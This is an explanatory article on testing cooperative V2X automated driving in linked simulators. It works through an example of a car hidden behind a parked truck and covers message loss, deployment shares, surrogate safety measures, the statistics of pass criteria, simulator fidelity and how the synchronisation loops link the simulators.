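# Testing the safety and cybersecurity of cooperative automated driving in simulation: what the results can and cannot establish

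## Cooperative driving and the case for simulating it first

In cooperative automated driving, vehicles use radio messages as well as their own sensors to perceive the road, warn of danger and coordinate manoeuvres. Engineers call this exchange vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication because the messages pass between vehicles, roadside equipment, other road users and networks. For example, a car may receive a warning that a vehicle several places ahead has braked hard, a junction may broadcast what its cameras detect, and trucks may follow one another in a platoon at gaps too short for a human driver. Developers usually test such functions in linked simulators of traffic, vehicles, sensors and radio before trying them on a test track or a public road.

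*OpenCDA* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2021), an open-source framework for simulating cooperative driving, follows an industry standard that grades cooperation by whether participants share their status, share their intentions or seek agreement on a joint plan. Most cooperative systems on the road today only share status.

### What the messages carry

The most common V2X message is the awareness message, a short broadcast, sent up to about ten times a second, that gives a vehicle's position, speed and heading. It is called the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM) in European standards and the Basic Safety Message (BSM) in American ones. Any receiver in range, typically a few hundred metres in the open, can use it. A vehicle sends a hazard warning when it breaks down or makes an emergency stop, and repeats it while the danger lasts. Volkswagen's system, Car2X, sends such warnings directly from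 car to car, without the mobile network and so without data charges, according to eeNews Europe's *Car2X vehicle to everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe*. Roadside units, the fixed radios at junctions and along motorways, send other messages, such as the state of the traffic signals.

An awareness message describes only its sender, while a shared-perception message describes what the sender's sensors detect, which can include pedestrians, cyclists and cars that have no radio. *Vehicle-to-Everything Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three forms of sharing. Vehicles can exchange raw sensor data, which preserves the most information but takes the most bandwidth. They can exchange features, the intermediate numbers that a neural network extracts from the raw data. Or they can send lists of detected objects, which are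 compact but lose the most detail. *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility* (Boban, Bazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes sharing raw data over V2X channels as practically infeasible. The standard European message therefore carries objects, and the sender has to choose which ones are worth transmitting.

Standards bodies are also working on manoeuvre coordination messages, which carry a vehicle's planned trajectory so that, for example, two cars can coordinate which goes first. Boban and colleagues point out that these messages, like awareness messages, leave out road users without a radio. They argue that awareness messages are effective only if most or all vehicles send them. Shared perception is less affected because one well-placed sender can report many objects that transmit nothing themselves.

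### Two radio families, and signatures

Direct V2X radio comes in two families, both using a band near 5.9 GHz. The older one derives from Wi-Fi and is called DSRC (dedicated short-range communication) in the United States and ITS-G5 in Europe. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Approves C-V2X Technology for Connected Vehicles Ahead of Final ITS Rules* (2023), a law firm's account of the American rules, describes DSRC as on-board and roadside units broadcasting to nearby units. The newer family, cellular V2X or C-V2X, takes its signal design from 4G and 5G phone networks, but its direct mode lets vehicles transmit to each other without a base station.

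Wi-Fi-based and cellular radios cannot decode each other's messages, and they share the channel differently. A Wi-Fi-based radio listens and transmits when the channel is free. A cellular radio in direct mode picks a recurring time slot that it has found unused and keeps it for a while. If two cellular radios out of each other's range pick the same slot, their messages can collide several times in a row, so losses may come in runs. Losing ten messages in one second is a more serious problem for a safety function than losing ten over a minute.

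V2X safety messages are unencrypted so that every road user nearby can read them, but each carries a digital signature to protect it. An authority issues the vehicle a certificate for a public key, and the vehicle signs each message with the matching private key. The receiver checks the signature against the public key, then the certificate against the authority's own key. If both checks succeed, a device that the authority approved sent the message and nobody altered it on the way. The certificates don't contain the owner's name, and a car switches between many short-lived ones to make it harder to track.

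Under the European scheme, a sender normally saves airtime by attaching its full certificate only about once a second and a short fingerprint of it in between. A receiver that has just come into range may therefore have to wait for the full certificate before it can verify the sender's messages, and a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 14 m in one second. A valid signature also does not guarantee that a message is true, because a certified unit with a faulty position input will still sign the wrong position. Misbehaviour detection is meant to address this problem, and the US Department of Transportation bulletin *Georgia Event Showcases New Multimodal Trip Planning Tool* announced multi-vendor tests of it in June 2026.

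### A car hidden behind a truck

Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) need a mostly clear path to an object. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how other vehicles, roadside structures and street layout restrict a car's field of view, leaving less time to anticipate hazards. Better sensors help little when a solid obstacle blocks the view. Huang and colleagues give the example of a parked food truck that hides a running child from an approaching car until a second vehicle with a view of the child sends the car information about the child's movements.

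A close relative of that case serves as the example from here on. A car approaches a junction at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. A truck parked at the corner hides a second car, which is about to cross from the side road. The approaching car takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is the distance covered while reacting plus the distance covered while braking:

d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9²/(2 × 6) ≈ 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 m

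The approaching car's sensors detect the crossing car only 15 m before the point where the two paths meet. The approaching car travels 6.9 m while reacting, which leaves 8.1 m for braking, and it reaches the crossing point at about 35 km/h. To stop in time, it would have to brake at 12 m/s², twice the assumed rate.

A radio message could arrive when 60 m remain. The software then has to verify the signature, project both cars forward from their positions, speeds and headings, find that the paths will meet, and brake. The car has 37 m to spare, or 2.7 s at the initial speed. If it starts braking at once, a deceleration of 1.8 m/s² is enough, which passengers would hardly notice. Even with a full second of reaction time and only 4 m/s² of braking on a wet road, the car needs 38 m to stop.

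The outcome in this example therefore depends on whether a usable message arrives early enough and whether the software acts on it, rather than on the brakes. Neither is certain. An awareness message includes any error in its sender's satellite positioning, and Zhang and colleagues note that positioning suffers between tall buildings, which block and reflect the signals. An error of a few metres can make the crossing car appear to be in the wrong lane or short of the stop line. The truck also obstructs the radio signal, not just the camera's view, and the 60 m figure holds only if enough of the signal gets past it.

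The crossing car also needs a radio, unless something else reports its presence. A roadside unit with a camera could do this, as could the parked truck if it has sensors that stay on while it is parked.

### Who has the radios in late 2026

Boban and colleagues reported in October 2026 that several markets had limited V2X deployments, but none had a massive one. The three largest markets have taken different approaches to deployment.

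The FCC, which regulates civilian spectrum in the United States, kept 30 MHz of the band, from 5.895 to 5.925 GHz, for transport and required users to move from DSRC to C-V2X. Under FCC instructions from 2025, existing licence holders may run Wi-Fi-based roadside units only until December 14, 2026. Federal money has gone mainly into pilot sites. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* describes the progress of a $60 million programme with sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah. Texas held its readiness demonstration in July 2026 and Utah in August, with Arizona's due later in the year. The Arizona team plans to equip 750 signalised junctions and about 400 vehicles, according to ITS America's *Saving Lives with Connectivity*.

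There are almost two equipped junctions for every equipped vehicle. The functions demonstrated in Texas and Utah included priority for emergency vehicles, warnings of red-light violations and protection for pedestrians, all of which can work between one equipped vehicle and one equipped junction. Automated cooperation is further behind. In September, USDOT was still inviting proposals for small prototypes, with up to $5 million available in total. USDOT's national plan, *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024), has no legal force. LAist's *U.S. presses the reset button on technology that lets cars talk* reported its targets for 2028 as V2X infrastructure on 20% of the National Highway System and at signalised junctions in a quarter of the largest metropolitan areas.

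Europe has more equipped cars but less roadside equipment. Juan Alamo, a safety engineer at Toyota, put the totals at 2.5 million vehicles and around 3,000 roadside units, the trade magazine Traffic Technology Today reported in spring 2026. Volkswagen has built about 2.3 million Car2X vehicles in Europe, according to eeNews Europe. The two vehicle figures may not cover the same things, but they suggest that Volkswagen made most of the equipped cars. The European Union has roughly 250 million passenger cars, so about one in a hundred is equipped.

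In China, 344,000 new passenger cars had factory-fitted C-V2X in the first half of 2026, according to *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026), an article in the newspaper National Business Daily. That is 4.03% of the new cars in a market tracker's data, and a much smaller share of all cars on the road. The country had more than 11,000 roadside units at the start of the year. A draft national standard would require direct C-V2X radios in new commercial buses and trucks 25 months after it takes effect, but the evidence for a wider mandate comes from one unnamed industry insider. Carmakers may feel pressure sooner from C-NCAP, the Chinese programme that rates new cars for safety. Its 2027 edition has six C-V2X test cases, including one in which a crossing car is hidden from view.

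These shares matter more than they seem to, because both the sending and the receiving car need a radio for an awareness message to work. If a share p of cars have one and the cars mix at random, both cars at the junction have one with probability p². At 1% that is one meeting in 10,000, at 4% one in 625, and at 50% one in four. Shared perception improves the odds. Suppose that the approaching car has a radio, that 10% of all other cars do, and that five of those others have a clear view of the crossing car and sensors able to detect it. The chance that the crossing car transmits its own presence is 10%, but the chance that it or at least one of the five does so is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%.

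### The case for simulating first

Researchers may not stage a crash among the public to see whether a warning prevents it. Jamming the radio band at a working junction, or broadcasting the position of a car that does not exist, would also put strangers at risk and in most countries break the law. In a simulator, crashes and attacks are ordinary test cases. Cost is another reason to simulate, even when a field experiment would be safe. Xu and colleagues name it as a main barrier to research on cooperative driving, because field experiments need several expensive automated vehicles and a very large test area.

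The more scientific advantage of simulation is exact repetition. On a road, traffic, light and tyre temperature vary between approaches to the junction, and any of these may explain why a driver brakes in time one day and too late another. A simulator with fixed starting conditions and fixed random numbers can replay the same approach and change only one thing, for example by setting the message delay to 0.1 s, then 1 s, then 3 s. In the example, the car has room to stop at the first two delays but not at the third, and only the delay can explain the difference.

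Simulation also lets developers vary the share of equipped vehicles at will, which no road trial can do. A panellist quoted by AASHTO Journal, a publication of the American state highway officials, said that measuring the benefits of V2X takes a lot of equipped vehicles. For now, they exist in the necessary density only in models. A developer can simulate the same city with 5%, 30% and 90% of vehicles equipped and find out at what share a function begins to help or the radio channel begins to fill up.

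Serious crashes are also rare. Roughly one person dies on American roads for every 130 million kilometres driven. A test fleet would need to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to record a handful of fatal crashes, and few of those would involve a hidden crossing car. Yizhuang, a Beijing district and one of China's most intensive test areas, has accumulated 13 million kilometres, according to 范. At the American rate, about 0.1 deaths would be expected over that distance. A simulation can start every run with the truck already parked and the crossing car on its way, though the number and choice of runs still limit what the results can show.

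### What the authors leave out

The case against relying on such results is that a simulation contains only what its developers put in. For example, in the version of OpenCDA that Xu and colleagues describe, the module that passes V2X messages between vehicles treats every transfer as lossless. If the junction were simulated in that version, all of the crossing car's messages would arrive whether or not the truck was there, and the approaching car would get its warning at 60 m every time. A thousand successful runs would confirm that the braking logic works when the car receives the message, but could not show whether the message would arrive in practice.

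Xu and colleagues write that no model can fully replicate the world, and that a model should be only as detailed as the test requires. They want to learn whether a certain level of message loss upsets the flow of traffic. Discarding messages at random is enough for that because the loss rate is an input, and a full network simulator would mostly slow the work down. At the junction, however, the message loss behind the truck is part of what the tester wants to learn, and discarding messages at random can give badly misleading results.

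Suppose that the model drops 30% of messages independently. In the 2.7 s available to the approaching car, the crossing car sends about 26 messages. The chance of losing all 26 is 0.3²⁶, far less than one in a trillion, so the simulated car will in practice always receive a warning. If instead the truck blocks the radio path for most of the approach, all 26 messages are lost together and the approaching car has only its own sensors. Both situations could have the same average message loss over a day of traffic.

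Published estimates of benefits deserve the same scrutiny. USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology*, a catalogue of evaluation results, lists a 99% lower crash count at junctions where roadside sensors guide drivers and pedestrians. The figure comes from a simulation study in California, so it depends on how the model represents detection, message delivery and people's response to the guidance. Claims that Car2X warnings could prevent a large share of Germany's rear-end collisions also rest on simulation. These claims may be correct, but a model in which every driver heeds a warning will show a large benefit regardless of how well the radio performs.

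Road trials can expose a system to conditions that nobody thought to specify. During the Texas demonstration, rain fell so heavily in a storm that drivers could barely make out the signals, and USDOT reports that the V2X system went on sending signal states and detecting pedestrians. This is weak evidence of safety, because it covers one storm at one prepared junction and comes from the programme's sponsor. But a simulation would have included the storm only if someone had decided to model heavy rain and had known how it affects cameras, tyres and radio. Simulated attacks are likewise limited to methods that the test's designers have thought of, which is a more serious problem because real attackers deliberately look for others.

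None of this makes road trials a substitute, for they cannot supply the crashes, the attacks or the equipped fleets. The usual course is to simulate first, compare the model with measurements, as approval rules increasingly require, and replace simulated parts with real ones step by step. Engineers name the steps after whatever they place "in the loop", meaning that its outputs change the simulated world and the changed world supplies its next inputs:

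- **Model in the loop:** the driving function exists only as a design model, such as a block diagram or a set of equations, and runs against a simulated vehicle and surroundings.
- **Software in the loop:** the actual program code replaces the design model, but runs on an ordinary computer with everything around it still simulated.
- **Hardware in the loop:** a real device, such as a V2X radio unit, works with simulated inputs.
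- **Vehicle in the loop:** a real vehicle, usually on a test track or a test bench, reacts to partly or wholly virtual traffic.

Each step removes some assumptions and keeps others. Testing a real radio unit on a laboratory bench can show how long the unit takes to verify the crossing car's signature. But if the signal reaches the unit through a cable from a channel simulator, the parked truck's effect on the signal is still whatever the simulator's developers programmed.

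## Deciding what a simulated test is meant to show

The tester has to settle on a claim before choosing the models, because a crude model of the parked truck may be good enough for one conclusion and useless for another. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, concludes that finding failures, comparing versions, passing or failing a system and estimating its risk on the road require different evidence. It also distinguishes false confidence, which comes from a simulator that is more benign than reality, from false alarms, which are simulated failures that would not happen on a road.

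### Four claims

The easiest claim to support is that a fault exists, because one run is enough. If the approaching car receives the message at 60 m and still drives into the crossing car, something is wrong. The claim fails only if the result is a false alarm, for example because the simulator stamped the message with a time that no real radio would produce.

Finding no fault in simulation proves much less than finding one. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. The results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but mostly when neither simulator showed a failure. Both showed a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. In a scenario where a slower car cuts in, searches that used only the simple simulator ran about 600 tests each and found no failure that recurred in the detailed one.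 Searches in the detailed simulator found about 129 failures in 320 tests. Because both are simulators, these figures show how much their results differ, not how accurately either reproduces real driving.

Claiming that design A does better than design B under the same conditions requires more. The tester runs both through identical scenarios with identical random numbers, and errors that affect both equally tend to cancel out. If the simulated tyres grip too well, both cars stop too early and the ranking probably stays the same. An error that favours one design can reverse the ranking. Suppose that A brakes on the first message from the crossing car and B waits for three that agree. If the simulator drops 30% of messages independently, waiting delays B by about 0.3 s on average, and B looks better because it brakes less often for faulty positions. But if real messages are lost in long runs,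 B may still be waiting when the car reaches the junction.

To claim that the failure rate under stated conditions is below x, the tester needs many runs and a model in which events occur as often as they do in reality. An error that doesn't change any ranking can still make this claim false. If the simulated truck blocks all messages in 1% of runs and a real one does so in 5% of approaches, the simulated failure rate could be too low by a factor of five.

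The most demanding claim is that the crash rate on real roads will be below y. Any of the errors above can make it false, and so can a wrong estimate of how often trucks park at corners, even if the simulated physics is perfect. Conditions that the designers left out can also make it false, and Lambertenghi and colleagues note that repeated success in the tests does not resolve this problem.

### The system under test and its scenarios

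Once the claim is settled, the tester draws a boundary around the system under test. If it contains only the braking software, the tester can feed messages straight in, and a pass means that the software brakes correctly when it receives them. A claim about the whole cooperative function needs a wider boundary that includes the crossing car's positioning and transmitter and the approaching car's receiver, signature check, software and brakes. The simulation must then reproduce the truck's effect on the signal realistically. A narrow boundary is legitimate if the claim is equally narrow. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, permits idealised perception in its virtual tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe this as support for a bounded assessment, not as proof that perception is robust.

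Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, set out the four levels of detail at which test scenarios are usually described. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a parked truck hides a crossing car", and an abstract scenario puts it in machine-readable form. A logical scenario adds ranges of values, such as approach speeds from 30 to 60 km/h. A concrete scenario fixes every value and is ready to run.

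The values can come from an engineer's judgement, recorded traffic, crash reports or an algorithm. Of the 235 studies surveyed by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 157 used scenarios generated in simulation and 73 used reconstructions of real situations, with some using both. For the junction, real cases are valuable because invented ones tend to leave out irregular driving. Most research on V2X braking has dealt with rear-end collisions, according to *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025), and an earlier simulation of crossing cars by the same team assumed constant speeds. A driver who creeps forward, hesitates and then accelerates is harder to predict from the latest awareness message. Crash reports include such drivers, but only those whose encounters ended in a crash.

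Search algorithms generate scenarios by altering the values of earlier ones to bring the vehicle closer to a collision. This is a good way to find faults, but the share of tests that fail does not measure how often the system fails in traffic. Sorokin and colleagues tested the same driving software in the same pedestrian scenario with different search methods. About 20% of the tests failed when the search used only a detailed simulator, and 60% failed when an algorithm chose between that simulator and a less detailed one.

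The international standard ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) describes how to turn scenarios into tests for automation of Level 3 and higher, where the system does the driving, at least under set conditions. The tester relates the scenarios to the system's requirements, its intended operating conditions and the test objective, then ranks them by criteria such as frequency, criticality and complexity. Each selected scenario becomes a test case once the tester adds the inputs, steps, test platform and expected results.

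After the run, the tester checks whether the test was executed as specified. At the junction, for example, if the simulated crossing car sets off two seconds late, the cars never come into conflict, so a run without a crash should not count as a pass. The standard also has the tester evaluate whether the simulation was valid and how often the situation occurs in reality.

### The share of equipped vehicles

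Anyone running a cooperative test also needs to state what share of vehicles have radios. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) found that the probability of detecting a braking vehicle over V2X rises roughly with the square of that share, as the p² calculation above suggests, while the probability of detecting one with on-board sensors rises roughly in proportion to the share of cars that have them.

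Shared perception should do better when few vehicles are equipped, but not everywhere. *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (2026) simulated it at several sites, including a dense one in Changchun, China, where views are often blocked. With 90% of vehicles equipped, the risk there was still 42% of its level without V2X. The risk measure averages the worst tenth of cases, which may be why it falls so slowly as more vehicles are equipped.

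Varying the share of equipped cars can change more than the number of messages. *NS3Learn* (2026), a study of radio reception for safety assessment, raised the share from 1% to 100% in six steps while holding total traffic constant. The equipped cars followed one another at a gap of 0.6 s under cooperative cruise control, and the others used an ordinary driver model. If near misses changed between two steps in such a set-up, the cause could be the warnings, the shorter gaps or the extra load on the radio channel. Repeating the runs with the same cars and gaps but the warnings switched off would isolate the effect of the warnings.

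A simulation in which 100% of cars are equipped for cooperative driving represents a fleet that no country has. The tester can instead use the share expected in a given market and year, or state that the result applies only to encounters between two equipped cars.

### Time to collision and post-encroachment time

Every run at the junction starts with a conflict, so the tester can record whether the cars crash and at what speed. In ordinary simulated traffic, crashes are too rare for that, so analysts use surrogate safety measures, numbers that stand in for crashes. *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting traffic conflicts, traces the two best-known measures to Hayward in 1972 and Cooper in 1984. The packet reception ratio, the share of messages that receivers within a given distance decode, can help explain a crash but does not measure safety.

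Hayward's measure, time to collision (TTC), is the time left before two road users collide if both keep their present course and speed. For one car following another it is

TTC = gap / (v_following − v_leading), if the following car is faster.

A car travelling at 50 km/h, 14 m behind a car travelling at 30 km/h, closes the gap at 5.6 m/s, so its time to collision (TTC) is 14/5.6 = 2.5 s. When the vehicles' paths cross, software projects both outlines forward and takes the time until they first overlap as the TTC.

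Cooper's post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving the area where the paths cross and the other entering it:

PET = t_second enters − t_first leaves

If the crossing car clears the area 3.0 s into the run and the approaching car enters it at 4.2 s, the PET is 1.2 s. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, stress that PET can be calculated only after the encounter is over. It can therefore be used to evaluate a run, but not to trigger a warning during it.

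Both measures can mislead. TTC is undefined unless the road users are on a collision course. Two trucks in a platoon, 5 m apart at the same speed, therefore have no TTC, although the second would have almost no time to respond if the first braked hard. The simple TTC formula is also inaccurate when road users are not moving in a straight line. Salah and colleagues report deviations of roughly 20% from the two-dimensional version, even for critical values below 1.5 s. PET does not reflect how the drivers avoided each other, so an approaching car that braked gently from 60 m and one that skidded to a halt just short of the crossing car can have the same PET.

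Thresholds for time to collision (TTC) also vary. Salah and colleagues give 1.5 s as a common limit, while *AgentDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving scenarios, uses 1.0 s for a near miss and 0.5 s for an unsafe event. An automated car that reacts in a tenth of a second may avoid a crash at a TTC too short for a human driver to do so. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Simulating the Unseen* that many encounters below 1.5 s end safely. They consider surrogate measures such as TTC reliable for ranking severity but unreliable for estimating absolute risk.

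*From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) points out that analysts usually compute these measures from vehicles that never crash, assuming that closer encounters are more dangerous. This doesn't explain what turns a near miss into a crash. On a real road, the cause may be a driver looking at a phone, and many traffic models don't include such drivers. Some analysts use extreme value theory to fit a statistical curve to the most extreme near misses and extend it to the point of collision. Li and colleagues object that this method depends on assumptions about the curve's shape that are hard to verify. If the near misses come from a simulator, the driver model largely determines that shape.

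### Pass criteria before results

ISO includes the pass and fail criteria in its definition of a test case, so they exist before the first run. Otherwise, a tester who sees four runs with a post-encroachment time (PET) of 0.9 s can move the limit from 1.0 s to 0.8 s and report no failures. Testers also need to set the number of runs beforehand, because a tester who stops whenever the figures look good will overstate the system's safety.

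For the junction, a criterion might be that 3,000 runs, drawn from stated ranges of speed, truck position and message loss, produce no contact and no braking harder than 6 m/s². Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest leaving the verdict unresolved when a plausible model error could reverse it. For example, a run in which the car stops 20 cm short is unresolved if the braking model is accurate only to within half a metre.

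### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Suppose that the function fails with probability p in each run and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, a calculation statisticians call the rule of three. A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.16%. If the developers then fix the fault, the count starts again because the system has changed.

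The bound requires independent runs, and replaying one scenario 3,000 times with the same random numbers counts as only one. It also applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the scenarios, so results from dry roads set no bound for wet ones. Running more simulations does not reduce an error common to all of them, such as assuming that every message arrives.

By the same rule, a test fleet would have to drive almost 400 million km without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the American rate of roughly one per 130 million km.

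### Weighting scenarios by exposure

To convert a failure rate per run into a rate per kilometre, a tester must know how often the situation arises. If an equipped car met a hidden crossing car once every 10,000 km, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean one failure every 10 million km from this situation alone.

Most campaigns cover several situations, but seldom in the proportions in which they occur in real driving. Zhao and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the failure rate θᵢ in each class of scenario by that class's share of real driving, wᵢ, and adding the products to get the overall failure rate, θ = Σ θᵢwᵢ. In the following invented example, the tester has run 10,000 approaches to the junction in each of three classes.

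| Approach | Failures in 10,000 runs | Failure rate | Share of real approaches | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing car in view | 2 | 0.02% | 95% | 0.019% |
| Hidden, signal gets through | 20 | 0.2% | 4.5% | 0.009% |
| Hidden, signal blocked | 1,000 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.050% |
| All runs pooled | 1,022 in 30,000 | 3.4% | | |
| Weighted total | | | 100% | 0.078% |

The pooled rate is more than 40 times the weighted rate because the signal was blocked in a third of the runs but is blocked in only one in 200 real approaches. But the weighted rate depends heavily on that small share. If the signal were blocked in 2% of approaches, with correspondingly fewer having a clear view, the weighted rate would be 0.23%. A claim that it is below 0.1% would then be false, even though the simulation runs were the same. In cooperative driving, these shares are also likely to change as more cars carry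 radios.

Exposure also affects how well testing finds faults. Zhao and colleagues compare scenario-based testing, which gives each class a chosen number of tests, with mile-based testing, where classes turn up as often as they do in traffic. Neither method is better in general. Suppose a fault occurs in only one of 20 classes, and scenario-based testing gives each class an equal 5% of the tests. If the faulty class makes up 0.5% of real driving, scenario-based testing covers it ten times as often as mile-based testing does, but if it makes up 30%, mile-based testing covers it six times as often.

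### Risk Estimation Fidelity

Zhao and colleagues used this reasoning to propose a statistical foundation for scenario-based testing. They argue that testers can cover every class of scenario without learning how much risk remains, and that they lack a sound rule for when to stop. The central quantity in the proposal is the probability of failure per scenario, with scenarios sampled as often as they occur in operation. A failure can be a crash, a near miss or another event that the assessor chooses.

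Their measure of a simulator, Risk Estimation Fidelity (REF), compares the failure rate estimated in simulation, S, with the rate estimated on the road, R. The simulator passes if

Pr(|S − R| < ε) > 1 − α,

where ε is the tolerated difference and 1 − α the required confidence. The difference has three components: chance variation in the simulated sample, chance variation in the road sample, and the simulator's bias. More runs reduce the chance variation, but only a better simulator reduces the bias.

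In the worked example, 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%) contain near misses. To pass, the simulator needs at least a 95% probability that its true near-miss rate is within 2 percentage points of the road rate. The calculated probability is 83%, so the simulator fails. With 4,000 simulated runs and 102 near misses, the probability rises to 91%, which is still too low. The developers then improve the simulator, which produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and narrowly passes.

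The road sample accounts for about 86% of the variance in the first comparison, so even unlimited simulation at the same 2.25% would have raised the probability only from 83% to about 85%. In the first version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues then ran 50,000 scenarios in the approved simulator, widened the result by the tolerance, and obtained a range of 0.7% to 5.0% for the real rate, with 90% confidence. The 500 road scenarios alone give about 1.8% to 5.0% with 95% confidence, so the simulation added almost nothing. In the revised version, they drop this step and ask for separate evidence that the simulator matches real operation.

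REF is less reliable when failures are rare. A small road sample will usually contain none, and Zhao and colleagues warn that REF may then certify a simulator that also underestimates the failure rate. By the rule of three, 500 road scenarios without a failure show only that the rate is below 0.6%. A tolerance of 2 percentage points is also far too wide for a claimed rate of 0.1%. Even when the simulator and the road have equal failure rates, the failures themselves may differ, and REF counts a missed hazard the same as a false alarm, although a missed hazard is much worse. REF is therefore better at identifying a poor simulator than at confirming a good one.

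Pairing real events with simulations of the same events can make estimates from a small road sample more precise. *Sim2Val* (2025) paired 138 real junction events in this way and used the differences to correct a larger set of simulated results. Without the pairing, an equally precise estimate of the closest distance to other road users would have required 807 real events. The reduction in real events depends on how strongly the simulated and real values are correlated. The correlation here was 0.995, in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from the vehicle's own recordings. For the hidden car, the simulator would also have to reproduce which messages got past the truck.

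## Connecting traffic, vehicle, sensor and radio simulators

To reproduce the junction with the hidden car, a testbed has to calculate how both cars move, what the approaching car's sensors detect and which radio messages get past the truck. No single simulator does all of this well. Ahmad, Abrar and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenCAMS* that traffic simulators lack realistic sensors and radio, driving simulators lack standard traffic models, and network simulators represent vehicle movement only crudely. Testers therefore use co-simulation, in which several simulators exchange data and share one simulated clock.

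### What each simulator computes

SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) simulates traffic by moving each vehicle along the road network with driver models, such as a car-following model that sets a vehicle's speed from the gap to the vehicle ahead. It can handle thousands of vehicles because it simplifies their physics and leaves out the 3D surroundings. SUMO can bring the crossing car to the junction at a plausible time and speed, but it cannot produce the camera image in which the truck hides that car.

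CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine, computes vehicle physics and generates sensor data from a 3D scene: camera images, lidar points, radar returns and satellite positioning data. It also simulates background traffic, but Xu and colleagues consider the rules that control those vehicles too simple to represent real drivers.

OMNeT++ and ns-3 simulate the radio network by moving from one event to the next instead of advancing in equal time steps. For example, one radio may start transmitting at 3.1472 s and finish 0.4 ms later, and the simulator then calculates which receivers could decode the message. OMNeT++ needs extensions for road traffic. Veins links it to SUMO, and Artery adds the European V2X protocols, including the rules for sending awareness messages. *VaN3Twin* (2025), a framework built on ns-3, takes vehicle movements from SUMO, CARLA or recordings. Recordings are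 suitable only for studying the radio, because a recorded car cannot brake in response to a warning.

A manager such as Eclipse MOSAIC can control the time and data of all these programs. Each simulator connects to it through an adapter called an ambassador, so a tester can switch to a different network simulator by changing one ambassador and keeping the rest. OMNeT++'s *Eclipse Mosaic (formerly VSimRTI)* traces the ambassador concept to an older architecture for linking simulations. Other testbeds link the simulators directly, without a separate manager.

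### One pass through the synchronisation loop

Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, published the loop that keeps Artery, SUMO and CARLA together. Artery keeps the clock. Before the run, the tester chooses whether SUMO or CARLA owns the vehicles, meaning that it calculates their movements while the other simulator copies them. Suppose that the time step is 0.1 s and that the clock stands at 12.0 s when the approaching car is 60 m from the crossing point. One pass then consists of six steps:

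1. Artery sets 12.1 s as the time to reach.
2. Artery advances SUMO by one step.
3. A coordinating program copies the vehicles' states from their owner to the other simulator. If CARLA owns them, the program reads the approaching car's new position, 58.6 m from the crossing point, and writes it into SUMO. If SUMO owns them, the program copies from SUMO to CARLA.
4. Artery moves its simulated radios to the new positions.
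5. Artery generates the awareness messages that are due and transmits them.
6. The coordinating program stores the sensor data or converts them into messages for ROS 2, a common toolkit for connecting the parts of a robot's software.

SUMO is the central controller in the paper's overview, but Artery has that role in the algorithm. The published loop also produces a dataset and has no step for sending the driving software's commands back to CARLA. In a braking test, the command has to reach CARLA before the next pass, or the car will drive on as if it had received no message.

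What a run can test depends on which simulator controls each vehicle. If SUMO controls the approaching car, SUMO's driver model determines how it brakes and CARLA only displays the result, so neither the driving software nor the tyres have any effect. A braking test therefore needs CARLA to control that car. OpenCAMS allows CARLA to control the car under test while SUMO controls the traffic around it.

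OpenCAMS also synchronises its simulators differently. SUMO has two clients, OMNeT++ and a script that controls CARLA, and it advances only when both have requested the next step. If OMNeT++ takes two seconds to compute 0.1 s of radio traffic, the other simulators wait at the same simulated time. A slow computer therefore lengthens the run but does not change its outcome.

### One awareness message from position to brakes

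The following timeline traces one message from the crossing car, sent by cellular radio, until the approaching car brakes.

| Stage | Typical | Slow | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the sender's position estimate | 50 ms | 100 ms | CARLA's satellite sensor and the sender's positioning software |
| Signing | 1 ms | 1 ms | Real security software or a fixed delay |
| Channel access and transmission | 50 ms | 96 ms | OMNeT++ or ns-3 |
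| Reception | Decoded or lost | Decoded or lost | OMNeT++ or ns-3 |
| Signature and certificate check | 1 ms | 1 ms | Real security software or a fixed delay |
| Fusion with the car's own sensor data | 50 ms | 100 ms | Driving software, with sensor data from CARLA |
| Decision and brake command | 33 ms | 67 ms | Driving software |
| Build-up of braking force | 200 ms | 300 ms | CARLA, if its vehicle model includes the delay |
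| **Total** | **385 ms** | **665 ms** | |

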